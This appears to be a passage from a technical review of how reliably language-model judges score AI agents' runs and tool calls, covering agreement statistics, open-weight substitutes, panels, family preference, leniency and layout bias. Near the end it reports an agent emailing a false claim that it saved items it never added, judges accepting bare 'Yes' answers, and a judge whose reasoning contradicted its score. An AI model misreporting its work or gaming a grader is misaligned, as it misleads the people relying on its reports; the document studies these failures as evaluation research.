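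Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models. The accuracy of these 30 judges ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. About half of the runs were successful, so these accuracies correspond to kappas of roughly 0.53 to 0.82. The most accurate judge used Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots from the run.

The models again made opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong:

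- With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were good runs that the judges failed. Often the judges relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier.
- With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 of them were bad runs that the judges passed. Often the judges accepted a partly finished task or overlooked a condition, such as "nearest" in a request for a parking lot.

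The newer Qwen and GPT models in the study by Ma and colleagues erred in the same directions. But GPT-5.4 Mini was fairly balanced in *iOSWorld*, so knowing who developed a judge is not enough to predict how strict it will be.

Overall accuracy also mattered more than precision, the share of a judge's passes that were right, when Wang and colleagues used the judges to rank agents. Across the 30 judges, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking, compared with 0.00 for precision. A judge that almost never passes a bad run can still rank agents poorly if it fails many more good runs from some agents than from others.

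### Why agreement varies between studies

The three studies with pass/fail labels for complete runs differ in how much guidance the judges had and in how the researchers obtained the human label.

| Study | Guidance for each task | Human label | Agreement between people | Judges' kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Written completion criteria | Majority of three experts | 89% | 0.58–0.74 |
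| Jang and colleagues | A list of criteria | One annotator | Not measured | 0.51–0.79 |
| Wang and colleagues | None written by people | Two to four students, then discussion | 88% | About 0.53–0.82 |

The ranges for the judges overlap almost completely, even though the guidance does not. The choice of judge within a study matters more than the choice of study. Comparisons within a study are also better evidence about causes, because the tasks and raters stay the same.

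Clear criteria help when human raters and model judges would otherwise understand the question differently. Credal traced most of its disagreements about tool use to different readings of its definition. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent such differences by having two experts split complex requirements into single checks with explicit pass conditions.

Two experts then rated the tasks and criteria on a five-point scale, and 95.9% of their paired ratings were within one point of each other. Such agreement is easy to reach when the average rating is about 4.5, since two people who give only fours and fives never differ by more than one point. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than the judges in the other studies, gave a slightly lower average rating of 4.27, compared with the experts' 4.46 and 4.53. These ratings measure how good the criteria are, not whether a judge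 applies them correctly to an agent's work.

A more detailed judging method can be less accurate. In the test by Wang and colleagues, one method had the judge model list the necessary sub-goals and then check each one. It was 3 to 13 percentage points less accurate than the simple prompt with all five models. The judge can list unnecessary sub-goals and may then fail a good run for not meeting them.

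Giving the judge up to 48 screenshots instead of only the final one, with the same simple prompt, raised accuracy by about 2 to 7 points, depending on the model. Adding a text description of the screen's buttons and fields made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

A judge also has to consider the evidence from the whole run together. Jang and colleagues tested a second version of their judge that assessed each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any step seemed to meet it. Its kappa with people was 0.61, compared with 0.77 for the version that assessed the whole run. It wrongly accepted 188 of the smaller criteria, compared with 79. If the office assistant booked the meeting and later cancelled it by mistake, the step-by-step version could pass the run because the booking had succeeded.

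**Disagreement between people.** How far disagreement between raters limits a judge depends on how many of them stand behind each label. Suppose each rater independently gives the wrong verdict on a share $e$ of runs. Two raters then agree with probability

$$1 - 2e(1-e)$$

The experts' agreement of 89.3% implies that each rater's error rate, $e$, is about 5.7%. A perfect judge would agree with a single rater on about 94% of runs and with the majority of three raters on about 99%, because at least two raters would have to make the same mistake for the majority to be wrong.

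The four judges in the study by Ma and colleagues agreed with the expert majority on 80% to 87% of runs, so by this estimate most of the disagreements were the judges' own mistakes. The real share is probably smaller, because raters tend to make mistakes on the same difficult runs, and both verdicts may have been reasonable on some of the 16 runs where the experts disagreed.

Many of the disagreements in these studies come from how strict a judge is, which a developer can partly control. Wang and colleagues applied all six of their methods to each run with GPT-5-mini and counted the votes. Requiring five votes to pass a run instead of three raised the share of passes that were right from 90.0% to 95.1%, but lowered the share of good runs that passed from 93.3% to 67.4%. A company whose agent issues refunds might accept failing more good runs and have a person review the runs that fail.

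## Agreement between open-weight and proprietary judges

The larger open-weight judges agree with proprietary judges about as often as proprietary judges agree with each other. This agreement makes the open-weight judges plausible substitutes, but it is weak evidence that either kind is right, because judges can share mistakes. Two judges can rank agents almost identically while reporting success rates up to 12 points apart.

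### Qwen3 judges at Dialpad

Laskar and colleagues tested whether a company that can't send customer data to an outside provider could use an open-weight judge instead. They had Qwen3 models of several sizes judge responses to CONFETTI requests and compared the verdicts with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3 judges with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with the proprietary judges on about 80% of verdicts, and the 32-billion-parameter model on more than 85%.

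Both figures are raw agreement. Laskar and colleagues give no kappa for the Qwen3 judges and did not check their verdicts against human judgments. The missing kappa matters because the proprietary judges passed most responses, and a judge that passed every response would have agreed with them as often as they passed one. Averaged over the three voice models, GPT-5 passed 80% of responses and Gemini 83% when the prompt left out the gold label, and both passed about 76% when the prompt included it.

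Laskar and colleagues do not state which prompt the Qwen3 judges received. If it left out the label, 80% agreement is no better than a judge would get by passing every response, and the 32-billion-parameter model may be only a few points better. If it included the label, that model is at least 9 points better than passing every response. The smaller judges may still have some skill, since a judge can reach 80% agreement without passing every response. If both judges in a pair pass 80% of responses, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38 and 85% to about 0.53.

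Even two proprietary judges would not agree on every response. Without the label, Gemini passed 89% of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live's responses and GPT-5 passed 81%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 8% of them.

### Six judges compared in pairs

AgentJudgeBench has a more detailed comparison of three open-weight judges (GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B) and three proprietary ones. Verma and colleagues counted how often two judges gave the same score (0, 0.5 or 1). The table shows this agreement as a percentage when the prompt included the gold label, followed by Cohen's kappa.

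| | QwQ-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 / 0.39 | 78.4 / 0.41 | 70.4 / 0.23 | 74.5 / 0.39 | 75.2 / 0.42 |
| QwQ-32B | | 89.4 / 0.61 | 85.1 / 0.49 | 80.7 / 0.41 | 79.7 / 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | | | 83.2 / 0.42 | 81.6 / 0.44 | 79.8 / 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | | | 76.5 / 0.33 | 78.4 / 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | | | 76.4 / 0.43 |

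The 15 pairs of judges agree on 79.1% of scores on average, with a mean kappa of 0.42. QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B agree most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agree least.

On average, the proprietary judges agree with QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on 81.7% of scores, but with each other on only 77.1%. A company that now uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 with this prompt would see fewer scores change if it switched to QwQ-32B than to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-OSS-20B would be a worse replacement, since it agrees with the proprietary judges on only 73.4% of scores.

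Most disagreements involve a score of 0.5. Claude gave 1 and GPT-OSS-20B gave 0.5 in 18.2% of cases, while one gave 0 and the other gave 1 in fewer than 1%. The published counts imply that these two judges agree on about 97% of verdicts if a developer counts 0.5 as a pass, and on about 73% if it counts as a fail. Kappa is about 0.3 either way, so the 97% mostly reflects how rarely either judge gives a 0.

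Prometheus 2, an open-weight model trained specially for judging, did much worse. It gave the same score as each of the other judges only 42% to 49% of the time, with kappas of 0.01 to 0.07. Part of the gap may come from its different prompt, which asks for a separate grade from 1 to 5 on each measure. But it also aligned far less with the programmatic scorer than the six general-purpose judges did, so its disagreement with them is not a sign of better judgement.

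### Why judges agree more without the label

When the prompt leaves out the gold label, mean agreement rises to 92.6% and mean kappa to 0.56. Agreement between Claude and GPT-OSS-20B rises from about 70% of scores to 90%. Having less information is unlikely to make the judges more reliable. Verma and colleagues attribute the rise to the prompt's default of full marks, which judges rarely depart from without a label.

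The two averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the agreement is chance. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives:

$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

Chance agreement is about 64% with the label and 83% without it. If judges gave only full or half marks, they would have to give full marks about 76% of the time with the label and 91% of the time without it to produce these figures.

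The default does not fully explain the rise in agreement, because kappa also rose, and kappa already corrects for how often both judges give full marks. Perhaps judges without the label deduct marks only for obvious faults, which are easy to agree on. With the label, they also have to decide whether a small departure from it deserves 1 or 0.5, and they disagree more about that.

When the judges did not see the label, pairs closer in size also tended to agree more. The rank correlation between kappa and the gap in size was −0.83, compared with −0.17 when they saw the label. The size ordering is partly guesswork because developers rarely publish the sizes of proprietary models, and the 15 pairs are not independent because they come from only six judges. But the result fits the Dialpad test, where the largest Qwen3 judge agreed most with GPT-5 and Gemini.

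### Ranking agents and measuring their success

Ma and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge affects their conclusions about agents. They had Gemini 3.0 Flash and the open-weight Qwen 3.5-397B use the same instructions to rescore the trajectories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had judged. The table shows each agent's success rate under each judge, in percent.

| Agent | Claude as judge | Gemini as judge | Qwen as judge |
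|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8 | 53.5 | 58.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 41.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 35.3 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 34.9 | 39.5 | 47.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 26.0 | 27.1 | 36.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 19.0 | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| GLM 4.6V | 19.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 11.6 | 15.1 | 21.3 |

The rank correlations between judges are 0.95 to 0.99, and every judge ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first. The judges differ much more on success rates, which average 31% with Claude as the judge, 35% with Gemini and 39% with Qwen. The largest gap between judges for a single agent is 12.4 points.

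A developer could use any of these judges to find the best of several clearly different agents, but the rankings are less reliable when agents have similar scores or are related to the judge. Claude and Gemini both put GPT-5.4 almost 7 points ahead of Qwen 3.5-27B, while the Qwen judge scores the two as equal, partly because it favours models from its own family.

The choice of judge matters more when a company sets a fixed target for release, such as an agent succeeding in at least half of its tasks. None of the ten agents would meet that target with Claude as the judge, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi 2.6 would meet it with either Gemini or Qwen. The measured success rate also affects estimates of how many customers will have a failed request and how many staff the company needs to handle those requests.

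If a company replaced Claude with Qwen as the judge partway through a project, its agent's recorded success would rise by 3 to 12 points without the agent improving. Subtracting a constant would not fix this, because the gap varies so much between agents. The company should have both judges score the same batch before the switch, then restart its records from the new judge's figure.

### What agreement with a judge implies about people

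A company may know how often an open-weight judge agrees with a proprietary one, and how often the proprietary one agrees with people. These two figures set upper and lower limits on how often the open-weight judge agrees with people, but the range between those limits is wide.

Let $a$ be the share of items on which the two judges agree, and $b$ the share on which the proprietary judge agrees with people. With pass/fail verdicts, two disagreements cancel out. If the open-weight judge differs from the proprietary judge, and the proprietary judge differs from people, then the open-weight judge agrees with people. Let $x$ be the share of items on which both disagreements occur. The open-weight judge's agreement with people is then:

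$$1 - (1-a) - (1-b) + 2x = a + b - 1 + 2x$$

The lowest possible value of $x$ is 0 when $a + b$ is at least 1, and the highest is the smaller of $1-a$ and $1-b$. The agreement with people therefore lies between

$$a + b - 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - |a - b|$$

For example, if $a = 0.80$, as in the Dialpad test, and $b = 0.86$, which was Claude's agreement with the experts in the study by Ma and colleagues, the open-weight judge could agree with people on 66% to 94% of items. If the two kinds of disagreement were unrelated, the figure would be about 72%. The inputs come from different tasks and different judges, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for Qwen3. Raising $a$ to 0.85 shifts the range to 71–99% without narrowing it.

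Human labels can narrow the range, and the most useful ones are for items on which the judges disagree. On every such item, exactly one of the two judges matches the person. If people side with the open-weight judge on a share $q$ of the disagreements, its agreement with people is:

$$b + (1-a)(2q - 1)$$

When $a = 0.80$, a developer can estimate the difference in accuracy between the two judges to within about 4 percentage points by having people label 100 randomly chosen disagreements. If the 100 items were instead drawn at random from the whole batch, the margin would be about 9 points, because only about 20 of them would be disagreements. Labelling only disagreements shows which judge is better but not how accurate either is, so the developer still needs labels for some items on which the judges agree.

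How often two judges agree also depends on the direction of their mistakes. On the 100 trajectories that experts labelled for Ma and colleagues, Claude was right on 86 and Qwen 3.5-397B on 87. Claude mostly failed good trajectories and Qwen mostly passed bad ones. Given the counts of each type of error, the two judges must have agreed on between 73 and 83 trajectories, whereas their accuracy totals alone would have allowed up to 99. Qwen, the open-weight judge, was therefore as accurate as Claude but disagreed with it on at least 17 trajectories, so low agreement with a proprietary judge is not enough reason to reject an open-weight one.

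### Shared errors

High agreement can also mean that two judges make the same mistakes. For pass/fail verdicts, a developer can calculate how often this happens from three figures. If the judges are wrong on shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of items and disagree with each other on a share $d$, they are both wrong on:

$$e_{12} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - d}{2}$$

If their errors were unrelated, this share would be about $e_1 e_2$.

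Jang and colleagues had six proprietary judges score the same 128 phone-agent runs. Pairwise agreement was between 0.74 and 0.90, except in pairs that included the unusually strict GPT-5.4, where it was between 0.53 and 0.74. They do not name the measure, but it is probably Cohen's kappa, because raw agreement could not be as low as 0.53. GPT-5.4 differed from the annotators on 28 runs and the other judges each differed on at most about 20, so any two judges must have agreed on at least about 80 of the 128 runs (63%).

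Leaving out GPT-5.4, the judges' kappas with people were only 0.67 to 0.79, so the judges generally agreed with each other more closely than with the annotators. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini were the two most accurate. Their published results imply 13 and 14 errors respectively, and a kappa of at least 0.74 means that they disagreed on no more than 15 runs. They were therefore both wrong on at least

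$$\frac{13 + 14 - 15}{2} = 6$$

runs. Unrelated errors would have coincided on only one or two. Some of the six may be the annotators' mistakes, since only one person labelled each run, but the overlap is large enough that the agreement of one judge is poor confirmation of another's verdict.

### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. Verma and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Pat Verga and colleagues that panels reduce the biases of individual judges.

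On AgentJudgeBench's hard requests, averaging all six judges' scores did not beat the best single judge, with or without the gold label. With the label, the panel reached 82.5% alignment, compared with 82.8% for QwQ-32B.

Averaging helped so little because it reduces error only when some judges score an item too high and others score it too low. Suppose, for example, that the programmatic scorer gives a plan 0.67 for order. If three judges give 1 and three give 0.5, the panel's average is 0.75, which is closer to 0.67 than any of the individual scores. If all six give 1, the average is also 1, which is no closer to 0.67 than the individual scores.

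The amount of error that averaging removes shows how often judges err in opposite directions. On hard requests without the label, the average judge was 21.4 points short of perfect alignment and the panel was 20.5, so averaging removed only about 4% of the error. With the label, it removed about 8%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the judges fail on the same records, though they do not report a correlation between the judges' errors.

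One suggested explanation for the overlap between judges is similar training data. A simpler one is that their shared prompt gives full marks by default. Testing a panel with a default of 0.5, or with a different prompt for each judge, would show how much of the overlap comes from the models themselves. Until someone runs that test, the result is a good reason not to pay for six judges with the same lenient prompt, but it is only weak evidence against panels in general.

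A panel can be much more accurate than a single judge when the judges' errors are unrelated. Claude, Qwen and Gemini were right on 86, 87 and 84 of the 100 trajectories that the experts labelled for Ma and colleagues. If their errors were unrelated within the good runs and within the bad runs, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the majority would be right on only 80 trajectories, fewer than any judge alone.

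A developer can reduce errors by combining a strict judge with a lenient one. Claude was strict and Qwen lenient, so they were both wrong on at most 5 of the 100 trajectories. A developer who accepted the verdicts on which the two judges agreed and sent the rest to a person would have had 17 to 27 trajectories to review.

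## Biases of judge models when they score tool calls

A judge is biased if its scores depend on something that has no bearing on whether a call is right, such as which company developed the agent. Scoring more calls does not average out this error. Researchers have measured two biases fairly well in tool calling. Some judges favour models from their own family, by about 3 to 8 percentage points in two studies. Judges with the same prompt also differ widely in whether they pass or fail doubtful work. There is less evidence on biases involving position, length, formatting and trust in the agent's own claims.

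### Measuring family preference

Family preference is a judge's tendency to score models from its own developer or model line higher than their quality warrants. A high score for a related model doesn't prove it, because that model may simply be good. Nor does a higher score than another judge gives, because the first judge may be more generous to every model. A method called difference-in-differences removes this general generosity. Let $A$ and $B$ be the pass rates that two judges give, where only judge A belongs to the family in question:

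$$D = (A_{\text{family}} - B_{\text{family}}) - (A_{\text{other}} - B_{\text{other}})$$

In the Dialpad study, Gemini 2.5 Pro is judge A and GPT-5 is judge B. The table shows how many points higher Gemini scored each voice model than GPT-5 did, based on the pass rates Laskar and colleagues published for six synthetic voices.

| Voice model | Average gap, no gold label | Range across voices, no gold label | Average gap, with gold label |
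|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | +8.1 | +6.0 to +10.9 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | +0.5 | −3.0 to +1.7 | +0.6 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | +0.4 | −2.3 to +3.0 | −2.4 |

Without the label, $D$ is 7.6 points (8.1 − 0.5) with either of the other two models as the comparison. That is about 24 of the 313 responses for each voice. The effect is also consistent, since the smallest gap for the Gemini voice model is twice the largest gap for either of the others.

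With the label, $D$ is 2.6 points against Qwen3-Omni and 5.6 points against GPT-Realtime-1.5. The second figure may combine two preferences, because GPT-5 and GPT-Realtime-1.5 both come from OpenAI. Qwen3-Omni is the better comparison because it is unrelated to either judge.

Ma and colleagues used the same method on the ten agents that three judges had rescored. The table adds the same calculation for a second pair of judges.

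| Judges compared | Gap for the first judge's family | Gap for other agents | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B minus Gemini 3.0 Flash | +6.8 | +1.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B minus Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +9.8 | +6.7 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 minus Gemini 3.0 Flash | −3.9 | −4.2 | 0.3 |

The Qwen judge favours Qwen agents in both comparisons, but the estimated preference is much smaller when Claude is the second judge. Claude shows almost no preference for Claude agents, although there were only two of them.

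The 5.5-point difference between the five Qwen agents and the five others is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 252 ways to split ten agents into two groups of five, only one gives a larger difference than the split by family. That one swaps Qwen 3.5-397B, the judge's own model, for Claude Opus 4.5. The Qwen judge scored Claude Opus 4.5 5.0 points higher than Gemini did, and its own model 4.9 points higher. For the four smaller Qwen agents, the gap was 5.9 to 9.0 points, so the judge did not favour its own model over the other Qwen models.

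Shared mistakes could explain part of the preference. The agents in this study had to read pictures, and 53% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures came from misreading them. If a Qwen agent misreads a number in a screenshot and the Qwen judge misreads it the same way, the judge will pass the run. But the smallest Qwen agents mostly failed at planning, and the judge favoured them too, so misread pictures can't be the whole explanation.

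### Finding out which judge is wrong

A gap between the judges' scores could mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro overrates the Gemini voice model or that GPT-5 underrates it. Laskar and colleagues describe the gap as a preference by Gemini, but some of their own figures suggest that GPT-5 underrates the model.

When the prompt left out the gold label, the pass rates Gemini gave rose by 6 to 8 points for all three voice models. Those GPT-5 gave rose by about 6 points for Qwen3-Omni and GPT-Realtime-1.5 but by only 2.3 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live. The gap between the judges therefore grew because GPT-5's pass rate for the Gemini model rose less than its rates for the other two, not because Gemini's rate for that model rose unusually sharply.

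The programmatic score gives an independent estimate of how far ahead Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live should be. The judges did not see the label. The leads below are in percentage points.

| Lead of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live over | Programmatic score | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 10.0 | 5.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Gemini's scores are closer to the programmatic ones in both rows. This is a good reason not to assume that the judge related to a tested model is the inaccurate one. It is not conclusive, because the programmatic score also counts argument values, which the judges' prompt does not mention.

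Human labels could settle the question. Laskar and colleagues' experts split almost evenly between the two judges overall, but they may still have strongly favored one judge on a particular voice model. Results for each voice model would show whether the experts sided with GPT-5 when the judges disagreed about Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live.

For the agents in Ma and colleagues' study, the evidence of bias is clearer for the Qwen judge. It scored the Qwen 3.5-27B agent 10.5 points above the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, while the other two judges scored it only 1 to 3 points higher. On the partial-credit database score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is slightly ahead, at 0.817 to 0.792. That score measures something slightly different from success, but it does not support a ten-point lead for the Qwen agent.

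The most direct test of whether a judge favours its own model family is to compare its false positive rate on bad runs from that family with its rate on bad runs from others. Ma and colleagues' 100 human-labelled trajectories include only 20 from a Qwen agent, which is too few. A developer would need about 120 bad runs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 15% to 30%.

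### When a model judges its own plans

GPT-5.4 was both a generator and a judge in AgentJudgeBench, so Verma and colleagues checked whether it scored its own plans too high. For each plan, they subtracted the programmatic score from the score GPT-5.4 gave, on a scale from 0 to 1, then averaged the differences for each generator.

| Measure | GPT-5.4's own plans | Other four generators |
|---|---|---|
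| Tool selection | −0.026 | −0.080 to +0.040 |
| Argument structure | −0.019 | +0.052 to +0.096 |
| Order of calls | +0.172 | −0.066 to +0.008 |
| Coverage of the request | −0.077 | −0.018 to +0.009 |
| Average | +0.012 | −0.024 to +0.034 |

The judge's average score for its own plans is within the range for the other generators, so there is no sign of a general preference. But it scores its own plans much higher on order, and lower scores on the other three measures offset this in the average.

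The extra credit for order may come from the scorer's strict comparison by position. If GPT-5.4 often adds harmless calls at the start of a plan, any sensible judge would give its plans more credit for order than the scorer does.

A second judge could distinguish between these explanations. Verma and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as a control and found that it didn't score GPT-5.4's plans unusually, but they published only its average over the four measures. GPT-OSS-120B is also an OpenAI model, so it is poorly suited to detecting a preference for OpenAI's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro would be better, and their verdicts are already public.

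Agents could also have an advantage on tasks written by a model from their own family. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios for MM-ToolSandBox, so Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 100 scenarios from the same outlines and tested four agents on them. The GPT-5.4 agent's success rate was 8 points lower on these scenarios than on the originals, while the other three agents' rates were 6 points lower on average, so GPT-5.4 had no advantage on the scenarios it wrote. None of the four agents was a Gemini model, so the test doesn't show whether the original scenarios favour Gemini agents.

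A developer can avoid most of this problem by choosing a judge that is unrelated to any of the agents being compared. If that is impossible, adding a second judge from another family will at least reveal a gap, and human labels for each agent can show how much of the gap to correct. A panel of judges helps only if its members come from different families.

### Leniency and strictness

A lenient judge passes work when it is in doubt, and a strict one fails it. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, put a number on this tendency. They assumed that a judge gives the correct verdict with probability $c$ and otherwise passes the answer with probability $\ell$, whatever its quality. The two error rates are then:

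$$\text{FPR} = (1-c)\,\ell \qquad \text{FNR} = (1-c)(1-\ell)$$

Adding the two gives $1-c$, so $c$ is the same as Youden's J. Dividing the first by the sum gives the leniency:

$$\ell = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}}$$

A judge with $\ell$ = 0.5 is neither lenient nor strict.

Thakur and colleagues had judges mark answers to 400 trivia questions, with the correct answers in the prompt. The first three rows of the table are from their study, and the last four use the error rates that Ma and colleagues measured against the expert majority.

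| Judge | Task | $c$ | Leniency $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | Trivia answers | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3 70B | Trivia answers | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Trivia answers | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | Agent runs | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Agent runs | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent runs | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | Agent runs | 0.56 | 0.08 |

By this estimate, in 2024 GPT-4 Turbo passed about 69% of the answers it was unsure of, and in 2026 GPT-5.4 passed about 8% of the runs it was unsure of. GPT-5.4 was just as strict with the phone agents that Jang and colleagues tested, with a leniency of about 0.02.

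The table doesn't prove that newer models are stricter in general, because the tasks differ and the prompt for the agent runs tells the judge to pass a run only if it meets all five criteria. In AgentJudgeBench, where the prompt tells judges to start from full marks, GPT-5.4's average score was within 0.04 of the programmatic scorer's for every generator. The same model can therefore be strict with one prompt and not with another. But the last four judges all had the same prompt, so the choice of model matters too.

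Thakur and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of answers that were too vague. In their example, the question asks for five Tudor monarchs, and the vague answer gives "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without the numbers that identify them. A booking that names Dana but omits the meeting's length has a similar fault. A developer should therefore test a judge on incomplete calls as well as obviously wrong ones.

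They also ran an easily copied test in which they replaced every answer with "Yes" or "Sure". Some judges accepted many of these answers, including Llama-2 70B, whose agreement with people on real answers was fairly high. For tool calls, a developer could submit an empty list of calls, a call to an unrelated tool, or the single word "Done". A judge that accepts many of these isn't ready for use.

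Setting a lower default score in the prompt can make a judge stricter. A developer who only needs an accurate pass rate can instead correct the measured rate using the judge's error rates.

### Position effects

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer whichever output comes first, or second, when it compares two. The usual test is to show the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of trajectories this way. In 76 pairs, it prefers the same trajectory both times. In 20 it chooses whichever came first, and in 4 whichever came second. Position decided the verdict in those last 24 pairs, more often in favor of the first output. The developer can count them as ties, which removes the bias from the ranking, but judging each pair twice doubles the number of judge calls.

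A pass/fail verdict on one output avoids this problem because there is no second output to prefer. This is a good reason to use pass/fail verdicts for single tool calls, especially since most deployed systems produce only one response per request.

But the order of other material in the prompt can matter. Thakur and colleagues listed the accepted answers to each question in three different orders. The larger judges gave consistent verdicts, while most of the smaller ones were more likely to change theirs. The order of the tool schemas could have a similar effect on a judge of tool calls. To check, a developer can shuffle the tools, score the same calls again and count the changed verdicts. Some verdicts will change even when the prompt stays the same, so the developer should also rescore the calls with the original prompt and compare the two counts.

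In a long trajectory, a judge's verdict can also depend on where the evidence appears. Some of the phone-agent judges that Wang, Gu and colleagues tested relied on the last screenshot even though they gave pass/fail verdicts. Listing the required outcomes and asking the judge to cite the step that achieved each one may help, because the judge then has to look through the whole record.

### Length, wording and layout

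Judges of chat responses sometimes prefer longer answers, but this bias is hard to measure in agent runs because length is related to quality. In MM-ToolSandBox, successful runs used 7% to 40% fewer tokens than failed ones, depending on the agent, so a judge that marks more long runs than short ones as failures may be correct. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to change it while keeping the content the same.

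*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes software for testing judges on altered responses. The software takes a response with a known correct score and has a language model produce a longer version, a shorter version, a paraphrase, and versions that change only the layout by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. A person can then accept, edit or reject each version. A reliable judge should give all these versions the original score.

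The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They scored items from two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and from PERSUADE, a set of school essays graded from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, averaged over the four models. The layout row is an average of three tests.

| Version | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
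| Unchanged copy | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Different layout | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter | 73% | Not tested | 48% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout affect judges more than changes in wording, but comparison with the unchanged copies gives this claim only limited support. On HarmBench, layout changes lowered accuracy by about 13 points and paraphrasing did not lower it. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about 26 points and layout changes lowered it by only 5. On PERSUADE, the judges did worst on the unchanged copies, so their errors there can't be due to the rewriting.

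The tests are also small, with about ten original items in each. One item can change a judge's score by up to 10 points, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The results don't show a consistent length bias, because longer versions did worse than unchanged copies on one benchmark and better on the other two. A drop in accuracy would not show whether a judge had overrated or underrated the longer response, so researchers who want to measure a preference for length should report the average change in score, with its sign.

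None of these three benchmarks involves tool calls, but Dev and colleagues also tested judges on 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, in which agents receive harmful requests that take several steps. Language models edited each transcript twice, once to break the scoring rules and once to meet them. People had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking versions, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test.

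| Judge | Bad transcripts passed (FPR) | Good transcripts failed (FNR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The original paper counts a violation as the positive case, so its false negatives are false positives here. Claude Opus 4.5 looks lenient and Gemini 2.5 Pro looks strict, but each differs from the other judges by only three transcripts. Even if all three differences went the same way, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.25, so these differences are no basis for choosing between the judges.

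Dev and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 because its written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. They did not see this in the other models, but Sonnet 4.5 was the main judge in MM-ToolSandBox and one of the six in AgentJudgeBench. Anyone who uses a judge with written explanations should check a sample of them against the verdicts.

Developers can remove most layout effects from tool calls by using a program to reprint each call in a standard form before the judge sees it. This works because spacing doesn't change the meaning of calls with the same arguments. Messages to the user are harder to standardise because a change in wording can change the meaning. The tests by Dev and colleagues are a good model for messages if developers use more items and include unchanged copies.

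### Trust in the agent's own account

An agent may report success when it has failed, and a judge that relies on the report will pass the run. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which the Qwen 3.5-9B agent correctly recognised three baby products in pictures but never added them to the shopping cart or wish list. The agent then sent an email claiming that it had saved them. The judge failed the run on all five criteria because it could see that the cart and wish list were still empty.

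The prompt in that study told the judge not to rely on the agent's statements. This is a sensible precaution, but Ma and colleagues did not test the prompt without it, so its effect is unknown. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen 3.5-397B had the same instruction and still passed about one in six bad runs, though those errors may have had causes other than trust in the agent's statements, such as a missed detail.

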